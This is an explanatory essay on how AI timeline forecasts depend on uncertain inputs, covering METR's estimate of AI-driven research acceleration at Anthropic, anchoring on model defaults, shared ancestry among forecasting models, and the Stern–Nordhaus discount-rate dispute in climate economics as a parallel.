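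METR tried to measure the overall pace of progress inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

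METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. At the central estimate, AI's contribution is then a speed-up of 1.7, the value Lifland and colleagues used to filter their simulations in November. Even if the 80% is right, the confidence interval puts AI's contribution anywhere from 1.4 to 2.4.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the argument. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) contrasts Anthropic's public statement in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2" with METR's calculation from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators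 implied a speed-up of 1.97.

### Estimates of the research inputs

Three other inputs affect how much AI can accelerate its own development: the rate of algorithmic progress, the returns to research, and how well labour can substitute for computing power. The table gives values that modellers used in 2025 and 2026.

| Input | Value | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | Crox, from Epoch AI's data |
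| | 5-fold | Kwa, for January 2026 |
| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research | 1.25 | Crox, following Davidson |
| | 0.8–3.3 | Implied by Kwa's ranges |
| Labour's share of research, relative to computing power | 0.12–0.35 | Kwa |
| | 0.3–0.7 | Greenblatt |
| Ease of substitution between labour and computing power (r) | −0.15, possibly 0 | AI Futures Project |

Most of these inputs are judgements informed by data. In the note for METR that introduced the eight-parameter model, Kwa calls the ranges "basically educated guesses" drawn from other models and conversations.

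If computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, effective compute grows by five orders of magnitude in 5.6 years at Crox's rate of algorithmic progress and in 4.5 years at Kwa's. More data may not produce a single rate, because researchers calculate efficiency by comparing how much computation two AI systems need to reach the same ability, and the result depends on how they measure ability. The AI Futures Project increasingly doubts that one number for training compute can determine what an AI can do.

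The ranges for labour's share barely overlap, partly because Kwa and Greenblatt define labour differently. Kwa's exponent applies to adding people to the work that AI can't do, while Greenblatt's applies to having the same people work faster. Extra people duplicate each other's efforts, so Kwa's exponent should be lower.

### Different inputs that fit the same history

Better records of the past may not settle these inputs, because several combinations of values can produce the same history. Statisticians call an input identifiable if different values would have led to different observations.

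Crox ran into this problem when updating Davidson's model. The playground assumed that research input grew by about 18% a year, which was far too slow for algorithms to become three times as efficient each year. Crox kept the return at 1.25 and assumed that research input grew 2.4-fold a year instead. But other pairs of values, listed in the next table, also give threefold progress. The last column assumes that AI takes over all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling the researchers doubles the pace of research.

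| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research | Yearly growth in research that fits threefold progress | Length of each later doubling compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.9-fold | 19% longer |
| 1.25 | 2.4-fold | 13% shorter |
| 2.5 | 1.6-fold | 34% shorter |
| 5 | 1.2-fold | 43% shorter |

All four rows match the same record of algorithmic progress, but AI research slows down in the first and accelerates in the others. An accurate measurement of research input would show which row is right. Measuring research input requires combining researchers and computing power into one total, which depends on labour's share.

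Past data also provide little information about labour's share, because labour and computing power have both grown quickly. Suppose staff double and computing power grows 2.6-fold each year, as Kwa assumes for the near future. Research output then grows 2.5-fold a year if labour's share is 0.12 and 2.3-fold if it is 0.55, a difference that would be very hard to detect in real data. If AI later multiplied labour by ten without adding computing power, output would rise 1.3-fold with a share of 0.12 and 3.5-fold with a share of 0.55.

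Sometimes one extra measurement is enough to narrow the range of plausible inputs. Kwa's combinations of coding speed-up and substitutability all fit the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output, but they imply very different amounts of time spent coding. Anthropic could rule out many of them by recording how its researchers spend their time.

Modellers often test a forecast by running it on past data. Kwa thinks this is probably not feasible for models of automated research, because AI did very little research before 2025. When titotal ran the AI 2027 model backwards, it produced impossible speed-ups for earlier years, which exposed a mistake. But even a model that reproduces those years perfectly could be wrong about what happens once AI does most of the research. The period in which AI may have noticeably accelerated research is only about a year long, and computing power for experiments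 also grew during that time.

### What only the milestone can reveal

Before transformative AI exists, evidence about the compute it requires can only rule out low values. Suppose a forecaster thinks the requirement is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude from 10²⁸ to 10³⁴ FLOP. If a developer reaches 10²⁹ without producing transformative AI, the forecaster's median rises from 10³¹ to 10³¹·⁵. Each further order of magnitude without success raises the median by another half an order of magnitude. Failures below 10³² would not change the estimate of a forecaster whose range starts there, so the two forecasters' estimates would converge only slowly.

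Evidence has probably ruled out Cotra's median of 10²⁸ FLOP for the lifetime anchor. If the best systems of late 2024 used 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, and that amount kept growing 12-fold a year, developers passed 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2026.

Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that the shortest of Cotra's horizons is also ruled out, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But Cotra's horizon is how long training takes to give feedback, not how long a task AI can complete. Language models learned largely from next-word prediction, where that horizon is about one second, and they can now complete tasks that take people hours. That looks more like evidence for short training horizons than against them.

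The time horizon needed for an Automated Coder has the same problem as the compute requirement, and measurements of progress towards it are becoming less precise. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. An input that researchers could estimate well in 2025 may therefore be more uncertain when it matters most.

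Modellers can reduce the importance of an unobservable input by building the forecast around a different quantity. When the AI Futures Project began extrapolating uplift, it replaced the required time horizon with a required uplift, which affects the forecast date much less. The forecast then depends more on current uplift, which is uncertain but can be measured.

### Whether measurements changed forecasts

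New measurements have changed some forecasters' inputs, though not always their disagreements. Before its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project saw early results from P-Zero Research's tests of AI systems' research taste. The results suggested that Claude Opus 5 was about as good as human experts on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3. Kokotajlo left his at 3 because it was already higher. This closed about a fifth of the gap between them on the input that Lifland considered their most important disagreement about takeoff.

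Forecasters can also revise their estimates of the past. The AI Futures Project has lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in April 2025, when the AI 2027 scenario came out. The speedup therefore looks further behind the scenario's schedule than it would under the original estimate.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

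| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
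| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd traces many of these errors to uncertainty about one input. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the two trends. The faster trend continued, and Todd had corrected for this by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since then. This is the clearest case of a measurement settling an input and changing someone's forecasts.

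Forecasts over a single year have sometimes done better. Epoch AI compared a survey's median predictions for 2025 with the results and found most of them fairly close. The median prediction for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. An error in a growth rate compounds less over one year than over several, so accurate short forecasts don't establish that someone has the right rate for a longer one.

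Trends did little to help predict AI's mathematical discoveries. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given such a solution only a 7% chance by December 2027, partly because of an expected gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas, which no one's trend line included as an input.

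Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Someone who expects organisations to take decades to adopt AI can therefore accept every result in Todd's table and still expect the economic transformation to come late.

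## Anchoring and false agreement among users of one model

Someone who opens a playground usually sees another person's numbers before entering their own, and may stay close to them without a good reason. Psychologists call this anchoring, which is unrelated to Cotra's biological anchors. Agreement among forecasts that share equations or data is also weaker evidence than it appears, because one mistake can make all of them wrong in the same direction.

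### Experiments on anchoring

*What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* describes the classic experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants watched a wheel of numbers stop at either 10 or 65. They said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the UN's members, then gave their own estimate. The irrelevant number shifted their estimates. The median was 25% for people who had seen 10 and 45% for people who had seen 65.

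Many Labs, a large replication project, reproduced the anchoring effect, although *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias?* points out that the shifts were smaller than in the original studies. A recent meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (2026), combines 2,601 measurements and finds an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remains large after a correction for publication bias. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves a typical answer from the 50th percentile to about the 80th. The effect varies greatly between experiments, and is weaker or absent when the anchor is random or when people have incentives or training to resist it.

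Someone who has studied the subject chooses a model's default, so it isn't random, and moving towards it can be reasonable. Collins makes a similar point in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* about an experiment in which researchers told participants that an AI was 85% accurate when its accuracy on the test was 66.5%. Collins is reluctant to call people biased for acting on information designed to deceive them. Likewise, users of a timelines model have learned something if they adopt a default because the author's argument is convincing, but not if they would have adopted any other default just as readily.

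### Preset sliders and displayed forecasts

*Where Should I Start?* reports four web survey experiments, with about 5,800 respondents, on how a slider's starting position affects answers. On 101-point scales, significantly more people chose the starting value when the slider began at 25, 50, 75 or 100. On scales with 7 or 21 points, the starting position had no consistent effect. Many inputs to a timeline model can take a wide range of values, like the 101-point scale. But survey respondents who leave a slider alone may just be in a hurry, while playground users may have no opinion about that input and want to keep the author's value.

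Another experiment tested whether forecasters move towards a model's output. Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, randomly divided volunteers in a seven-month geopolitical forecasting tournament into two groups. Both groups saw charts of past data, but only one also saw a statistical model's prediction. The researchers described each forecast as a weighted average:

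forecast = α × own belief + (1 − α) × model's prediction

The average α was 0.86, so people gave the model a weight of only 14%. Even so, the variance of their forecasts was 0.052, compared with 0.073 in the group without the model. (The paper's labels for the two groups appear to be swapped, but its text describes a decrease.)

Suppose one person expects transformative AI in 5 years and another expects it in 25, and both then give 14% weight to a model that predicts 8 years. Their forecasts become 5.4 and 22.6 years. The gap has shrunk from 20 years to about 17, although neither person has found out why they disagree.

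Abeliuk and colleagues also found that people trusted the model more when it confirmed what they already believed. They found that this tendency had a stronger effect than anchoring and reduced accuracy mainly when the model was poor. The researchers had to infer people's initial beliefs from the other group, so they couldn't easily separate confidence in one's own view from distrust of the model.

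In other experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore found that lay people follow numerical advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger and Park, 2024) reports that people who consulted an AI assistant made forecasts 24–28% more accurate than a control group's, even when the researchers had designed the assistant to be overconfident. Consulting a flawed model therefore doesn't always make forecasts worse.

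None of these experiments concerns AI timelines, and nobody appears to have published one that randomly gave people different defaults in a timeline model. The closest evidence is on question wording. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition of the milestone stays the same.

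### Whose numbers appear first

The AI Futures Model's website originally used Lifland's median inputs by default. A note in the top left corner identified them as his, but *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists four newspapers, including the Guardian and the Washington Post, that presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. In January 2026, the forecasters made Kokotajlo's inputs the default to reduce the confusion.

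Visitors who changed no settings would have seen the Automated Coder forecast for roughly late 2030 before the default changed and roughly 2029 afterward, although the equations were the same. The new default matched the forecast to the person most readers associated with it, but it also gave them an earlier date to start from.

A default can also favour one set of equations. Since August 2026, the website has opened with the version that extrapolates coding uplift, and users have to open a menu to choose time horizons or revenue instead. This default is sensible because the AI Futures Project prefers the uplift method, but a user who only adjusts the sliders will never test that method against the other two.

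### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky argued in an online comment thread about how Cotra's spreadsheet had affected its users. Kokotajlo recalled that when it came out, he changed each input to the value he thought more correct and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method could produce 2030 or 2050 equally well, Kokotajlo should admit that people start with an intuition and then look for inputs they like. Kokotajlo thought that playing with the model had instead changed his intuitions, though he found this hard to attribute exactly. He agreed that people have a strong tendency to fit models to their intuitions.

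The two accounts and anchoring each predict a different result. An experiment could distinguish them by asking people for a date, randomly giving them one of two sets of defaults, and asking again after they had chosen their own inputs.

| Explanation | What should happen |
|---|---|
| People fit the inputs to an intuition | They end near the date they gave at the start, whichever defaults they saw |
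| Using the model changes the intuition | Many dates move, by about the same amount under either set of defaults |
| People anchor on the defaults | The two groups end with different dates, each closer to the defaults it saw |

Without such an experiment, the best evidence is the forecasters' own history. According to the AI Futures Project's record, Kokotajlo's median fell from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 by November. Cotra posted her draft that September, so the timing fits his account, but OpenAI had released GPT-3 a few months earlier, which could also explain the change. The two figures also aren't quite comparable, because the project inferred the 2050 figure from a 40% forecast for 2040, and the 2030 figure concerned a "point of no return" that might come before AGI.

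Lifland's record is clearer. In December 2024, he moved his median for AGI from 2035 to 2032, partly because early versions of the AI 2027 model gave shorter timelines than he expected. He moved it to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to that model, and to 2035 in November after seeing intermediate results from its successor. Someone who only wanted to justify an existing date would have adjusted the inputs until the model produced that date. But Kokotajlo's account still isn't fully reassuring, because a model can change an intuition for the wrong reason. In April 2025, Lifland had moved his median a year earlier because of results that included the program's nine-month bug.

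Sometimes a forecaster can't separate a model's influence on their intuitions from their intuitions' influence on whether they accept the model. When Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, he credited an argument that Lifland and Jurkovic had developed for their model. He added that he probably found it convincing because recent events had already shaped his intuitions.

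Scott Alexander and one of his readers had a similar argument about Cotra. The reader suggested that social pressure might have largely determined her date, so that if she had used a correct rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else. Alexander replied that she had little freedom over that rate because only one suitable study existed. (Cotra did cite an older one, but a colleague's reading of it put the halving time at 13 to 36 months, which is also too slow.) The reader pointed out that her 2022 revision contained about five other changes that shortened her timelines. She therefore could have reached an earlier date in 2020 in other ways, but this doesn't show that pressure kept her from doing so.

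Part of Yudkowsky's complaint doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. If reasonable inputs can produce both 2030 and 2050, the equations alone provide little reason to prefer either date, so support for one has to come from evidence about the inputs.

### Models with common ancestors

The next table traces three things that timeline models have passed on to each other.

| Model | Cotra's method | Epoch AI's data | METR's time horizons |
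|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model (2023) | Similar compute requirement and growth rates | – | – |
| Superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet (2023) | Same equations and compute requirement | – | – |
| Direct Approach (2023) | Same comparison of required and affordable compute | Growth in spending and algorithms | – |
| Crox's re-run of Davidson's model (2025) | Through Davidson's equations | Growth in computation and algorithms | – |
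| AI 2027's time-horizon method (2025) | – | – | Main trend |
| AI Futures Model (2025–2026) | Threshold of effective compute | Capabilities index | One of three methods |
| Kwa's model (2026) | Through the AI Futures Model | – | – |

Some of these links are open to dispute. In the thread with Yudkowsky, another commenter insisted that the AI Futures models obviously don't build on Cotra's. The AI Futures models don't use her brain-based estimates, so an error in those estimates wouldn't affect them. But both her model and theirs assume that effective compute determines what AI can do, so an error in that assumption would affect both.

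Cotra's low estimate of algorithmic progress, about 1.3-fold a year when the true figure was closer to threefold, spread in several ways. Davidson's model had nearly the same rate. Karnofsky's 2021 summary used her results as one of its main sources, and Lifland has said that his own forecast that year was roughly the same as Karnofsky's. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, but none of her main changes was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Davidson's best guess a few months later was also about 2040. Because both models relied on similar compute requirements and nearly the same low growth rate, a reader could have mistaken the matching dates for independent agreement. Correcting only the growth in computation and algorithms moves Davidson's date to late 2034.

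A second estimate of algorithmic progress might not have revealed the error. Cotra's estimate was based on a study of image classifiers, the Direct Approach model's on work in computer vision, and the superforecasters' on a question about image recognition. All three rates were below threefold a year.

Forecasts can also spread through people who never run a model. Hadshar quotes the written reasoning of teams in the 2022 forecasting tournament. One team cited Cotra's move to an earlier date as a reason to expect AI sooner. On another question, it recommended deferring somewhat to experts such as Cotra and to the forecasting site Metaculus. The team also cited Karnofsky's probabilities and praised him for using several approaches, including Cotra's model. Anyone who counted Cotra, Karnofsky and this team as three sources would have counted Cotra's work three times.

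Sarma and colleagues treat expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models as independent methods, and argue that the signal is stronger because all three have moved towards earlier dates. The tournament shows why independence is doubtful for forecasting sites, whose users can read the models. It is more plausible for surveys of thousands of AI researchers, many of whom have probably never opened a timeline model. But all the methods also respond to the same news about AI, which is a good reason for them to move together.

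### How much agreement is worth

If n forecasts are equally accurate and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasts:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved questions to language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found a mean correlation of 0.77 between their errors. At that correlation, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more could never raise this above 1.3. The correlation between people in a crowd is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.2, three people are equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters.

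Nobody can calculate ρ, the correlation between timeline models' errors, until the milestone arrives, but an example shows how a shared input limits the benefit of averaging. Suppose three models use the same uncertain growth rate, which gives their forecasts a common error with a standard deviation of 4 years, and each forecast also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 years. Each forecast's total error then has a standard deviation of 5 years. Averaging the three forecasts reduces this only to 4.4 years, because the common error doesn't cancel. If all the errors were independent, averaging would reduce it to 2.9 years.

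Forecasts can converge without people copying a model. Spiro found that Metaculus forecasts moved towards the language models' answers after ChatGPT came out, but that the forecasts' movement towards the correct answers explained the shift. The test was too small to rule out some copying. It also required questions with known answers, so nobody can yet use it to find out why timeline forecasts have converged.

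### Remedies

The simplest precaution is to write down a date and rough inputs before opening the model. This lets the user see how far each number moved and ask why, though it doesn't prevent anchoring. Kokotajlo could have used such a record from 2020 to answer Yudkowsky.

A website could also hide its defaults until the user has entered something. In the slider experiments, people skipped more questions on the 101-point scale when the slider had no starting value. Empty boxes might therefore work better if users could leave some blank, see which ones they had skipped, and only then fill them with someone else's numbers.

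Rewards for accuracy may not reduce anchoring much. *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* found that rewards move people further from a given number only if they know which direction to adjust. A user would know the direction after reading an argument that the default doubling time is too short, but not after merely being told to be careful.

Choosing inputs without seeing the resulting date makes it harder to work backwards from a preferred answer. The AI Futures forecasters mostly tried to do this for their August 2026 update. The method works less well for people who have used a model for months, because they know which way each input moves the date. It also doesn't stop forecasters from anchoring on a colleague's inputs. Forecasters still need to look at the output eventually, because an absurd result can expose a bug. Before looking, they can save the blind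 inputs, then record every later change with a reason.

Showing several people's settings side by side gives users a range to start from instead of a single number. The August update compares the estimates of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, which makes clear that the inputs are judgements. But the three work together and influence each other. Kokotajlo, for example, lengthened his estimate of the doubling time of uplift partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Including a sceptic's settings would widen the range, if the sceptic accepts the equations.

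None of these precautions helps if the equations are wrong. To guard against that, forecasters need models with different structures and, ideally, different data. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that the best combinations of AI forecasters were both accurate and diverse. Grok 4 contributed disproportionately because its predictions were less correlated with those of the other models.

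A less accurate model can therefore be the better addition. In the example with three timeline models, averaging two of them gives an error of 4.5 years. Averaging one of them with an unrelated model whose error is 7 years gives an error of 4.3 years. If the unrelated model's error were 8 years, the average would have an error of 4.7 years, and the second similar model would be the better addition.

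## The discount-rate dispute in climate economics

Climate economists had a similar dispute in 2006, and within weeks one of them traced it to a single input. That autumn the British government published the *Stern Review*, a report led by the economist Nicholas Stern. Meeting its target would have required the world to start cutting emissions by about 3% a year almost immediately. Most economists who had modelled the question, including William Nordhaus of Yale, favoured small cuts at first and much larger ones later. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2006) called the Review's results "fundamentally correct in sign if not in size". He blamed the size on how much weight Stern's team gave to the distant future.

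### Integrated assessment models

Both sides used integrated assessment models, which join a model of the economy to a model of the climate. Nordhaus's is called DICE. *Gambling on the Climate*, in The New Rambler Review, explains that DICE works as a loop in which the economy produces emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and higher temperatures hurt the economy. One equation converts warming into the percentage of output lost, and another gives the cost of cutting emissions.

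DICE searches for the path of investment and emissions cuts that produces the most wellbeing over several centuries, with later wellbeing discounted. Each path has a matching carbon price, the tax per ton that would make those cuts worthwhile for companies. Stern's team used a different model, PAGE, which estimates the damage from a given path of emissions but doesn't search for the best one. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) found the connection between PAGE and the Review's conclusions "elusive, frustrating, and ultimately unsatisfactory".

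### The Ramsey formula

Emissions cuts cost money now and prevent damage much later, so a modeller has to compare dollars in different years. The discount rate is the percentage by which a dollar loses value for each year of delay. Economists often calculate it with a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = d + n × g

Here d is impatience, the yearly rate at which wellbeing counts for less merely because it comes later, g is yearly growth in consumption per person, and n measures how fast extra income loses value as people get richer. If n is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if n is 2, a quarter as much. The discount rate therefore reflects both impatience and the expectation that future people will be richer.

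| | d | n | g | Discount rate | Value today of $1 of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 25 cents |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 0.5 cents |
| Weitzman's guess at a typical economist's view | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | 0.3 cents |
| The same rate without impatience | 0% | 3 | 2% | 6% | 0.3 cents |

Damage a century away counts about 50 times as much at Stern's discount rate as at Nordhaus's. The last row combines the high discount rate with Stern's principle that all generations matter equally, a combination Weitzman also considered reasonable.

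Impatience received most of the attention, but it explains only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates. The other 2.7 points come from n and the growth rate, g. How they divide between the two depends on which is changed first, and averaging the two orders gives 1.65 points to n and 1.05 to g. About a quarter of the gap came from an ordinary disagreement about how fast the economy would grow.

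Weitzman reduced the policy question to one trade: should the world give up 1% of its output now to avoid losing 5% of output in a hundred years? The answer depends on

benefit ÷ cost = 5 × e^(−100 × (discount rate − g))

Growth enters the calculation a second time because a richer world has more output to lose. The ratio is 4.5 with Stern's inputs, which makes the trade clearly worthwhile, but about 0.1 with a discount rate of 6% and growth of 2%. Both sides would have found the trade worthwhile if both had set the discount rate less than 1.6 percentage points above growth. With Stern's n of 1, growth cancels out of the calculation, so anyone who accepted that value could ignore the argument about growth.

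The result also depends on the damage estimate. Weitzman noted that economists commonly expected losses of 0–3% of output after a century. If the true figure is 1%, the trade narrowly fails even at Stern's discount rate.

### Nordhaus's test

In the 2007 version of his critique, Nordhaus ran DICE with his own inputs and then with Stern's values for d and n. He left the equations and other inputs unchanged.

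| DICE run | Best carbon price in 2015, per ton of carbon | Per ton of CO₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's discounting | $35 | about $10 |
| Stern's discounting | $360 | about $98 |

The *Stern Review* had estimated that each ton of CO₂ did about $85 of damage, which is close to what DICE gave with Stern's discounting. The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, because the *Review*'s assumes that emissions continue unchecked. Still, two different models gave similar results with the same discounting, which is good evidence that the discounting explained most of the original gap.

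In a third run, Nordhaus kept impatience near zero but raised n until the model's return on capital matched what investors actually earned. With growth of 2%, for example, an n of 2.7 gives a discount rate of 5.5% even if d is only 0.1%. The carbon price fell almost all the way back to his original figure. The discount rate as a whole therefore explained the dispute, rather than impatience alone, and persuading Nordhaus to treat all generations equally might not have changed his policy at all.

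### An ethical choice or a market price

Stern's team argued that the only good reason to discount future wellbeing is the small chance that humanity will have died out, which they put at 0.1% a year. Nordhaus replied that several other ethical views are possible. For instance, each generation might owe the next only as much total capital as it inherited, a view compatible with many discount rates. He thought the rate should match the returns people accept when they save and invest.

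His view has a practical argument behind it. A dollar invested at 5.5% grows to $211 in a hundred years, while a dollar spent on cutting emissions, at a return of 1.4%, yields benefits of only $4. The ordinary investment therefore appears to do far more for future people. But it helps them only if somebody leaves the money invested for a century and then gives it to the people whom climate change has harmed. Future generations can't make anyone do this. They also take no part in today's markets, which mostly reflect how people save for themselves and their families. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, accepted that comparisons with market returns are important but argued that those returns have limited ethical significance.

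Nordhaus also tested Stern's ethical principle by its consequences. He imagined a flaw in the climate system that would reduce output by 0.01% every year from 2200 onwards. By his calculation, the Review's method would justify spending $7 trillion today, or 15% of a year's world consumption, to remove it. Stern's d and n on their own give about 8%, which is almost as strange. If d rises to 1.5% and n stays at 1, the justified payment falls to about 0.04%. The choice of d affects the present value of damage much more when the damage begins in two centuries than when it occurs in one.

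People who argue this way treat a model's output as evidence about its inputs, as Kokotajlo and Lifland do when a forecast clashes with their intuitions. The argument isn't conclusive on its own, because someone firmly committed to equal treatment may accept the strange result.

### Catastrophes

Weitzman doubted Stern's discount rate as much as Nordhaus did, but he thought the Review might still be right because he saw spending on emissions cuts mainly as insurance against a small chance of ruin. The usual Ramsey formula has one number for growth, so it leaves out the possibility that people in 2106 will be poorer than people today.

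Suppose Nordhaus's d and n are correct. There is a 99% chance that consumption grows by 2% a year for a century, and a 1% chance that it falls to a tenth of today's level. With n at 2, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to people that poor as it is today. The unlikely disaster then accounts for 98% of the expected value of a dollar in 2106, and raises its value today from half a cent to 23 cents. That is almost the figure from Stern's discount rate, although nobody has changed their ethics. (The dollar has to be available in the disaster, so the argument applies only to measures that still pay off then.)

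If the disaster left people with a hundredth of today's consumption, the same dollar would be worth more than $22. The answer depends almost entirely on how bad the worst case is, and there are no past examples to estimate that from. In 2009 Weitzman proved that, under some assumptions about unlikely outcomes, the expected loss is infinite. Nordhaus objected that this result requires particular assumptions about the shape of the distribution's tail and how people value consumption close to zero.

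### The damage equations

In 2013 the economist Robert Pindyck called integrated assessment models close to useless for choosing policies. He agreed that the discount rate was arbitrary and had a huge effect on the models' results. He also argued that the equations relating warming to economic damage had no basis in theory or data, and that the precision of the results gave a misleading impression of knowledge.

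A formula that Weitzman proposed in 2012 illustrates the problem. If T is warming in degrees Celsius, then

share of output lost = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

The squared term follows DICE. Weitzman added the last term so that six degrees of warming would halve output.

| Warming | Loss with the squared term only | Loss with both terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
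| 4°C | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 6°C | 7.9% | 50% |

The curves are almost identical at two degrees of warming, so measurements of the damage so far can't show which is better. The trends that titotal drew through METR's time horizons had the same problem.

Pindyck also questioned the assumption that warming reduces the level of output but has little effect on its growth rate. If warming instead lowered yearly growth from 2% to 1.9%, output would be 9% smaller after a century, and the loss would keep growing. Nordhaus's test couldn't reveal this kind of mistake because he used the same damage equation in every run.

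Sterner and Persson (2008), in *An Even Sterner Review*, changed a different part of DICE. The standard version treats consumption as a single good, so more electronics can make up for a ruined coral reef. Sterner and Persson let the relative price of environmental goods rise as those goods became scarcer. They found that this could justify emissions cuts as deep as those implied by a low discount rate.

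Suppose material consumption grows by 2% a year while the supply of clean rivers stays the same. If people find it hard to replace one with the other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), the value of rivers relative to material goods rises by 4% a year. At Nordhaus's 5.5% discount rate, river damage worth a dollar at today's prices then counts for 24 cents if it happens in a hundred years, compared with half a cent without the price change. Nordhaus correctly identified why his policy differed from Stern's, but this was no evidence that his own policy was right.

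### What experts recommend

In 2018 Moritz Drupp and colleagues published a survey of more than 200 experts on discounting. They asked for each input to the Ramsey formula and a recommended rate.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience (d) | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Loss of value of extra income (n) | 1.35 | 1 |
| Growth (g) | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2.3% | 2% |

More than three-quarters of respondents found 2% acceptable, which is much closer to Stern's 1.4% than to Nordhaus's 5.5%. The comparison is imperfect because the survey concerned the rate for risk-free projects, while Nordhaus's rate matches the return on capital, which includes compensation for risk.

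The experts agreed less about how to derive the rate. Putting their mean inputs into the simple Ramsey formula gives 3.4%, about a percentage point above their mean recommendation, and most of them didn't follow the formula. Like the superforecasters who used Cotra's spreadsheet, they supplied inputs to an equation they didn't fully accept, though in this case they largely agreed on the output.

In Nordhaus's 2016 version of DICE, the best policy allowed about 3.5°C of warming by 2100. In 2020 Martin Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues updated the model's climate equations and damage estimates and used the surveyed experts' values for d and n. Under about three-quarters of the experts' views, the best policy kept warming within 2°C.

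In 2022 Kevin Rennert and colleagues built a new model and estimated that a ton of CO₂ does $185 of damage, compared with the US government's figure of $51. They used a near-term discount rate of about 2%, while the government had used 3%. At 3%, their model gave $80. So $29 of the $134 increase came from new science and equations and $105 from the lower rate, although the split could be different if the rate were changed first.

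Nordhaus's view of the dispute seems to have changed. The New York Review of Books reported that in a later book he concluded, to his surprise, that discounting was something of a red herring. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the tenfold difference in his 2007 carbon prices, unless the discount rate matters much less in later versions of the model.

### Official discount rates

Governments have to choose a discount rate even though economists disagree. The British Treasury used 3.5% from 2003 until this year. In December 2025 it appointed two economists to review the rate. Their report, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, June 2026), recommended the following changes.

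| | Old value | Recommended value |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience (d) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Loss of value of extra income (n) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth (g) | 2% | 1.5% |
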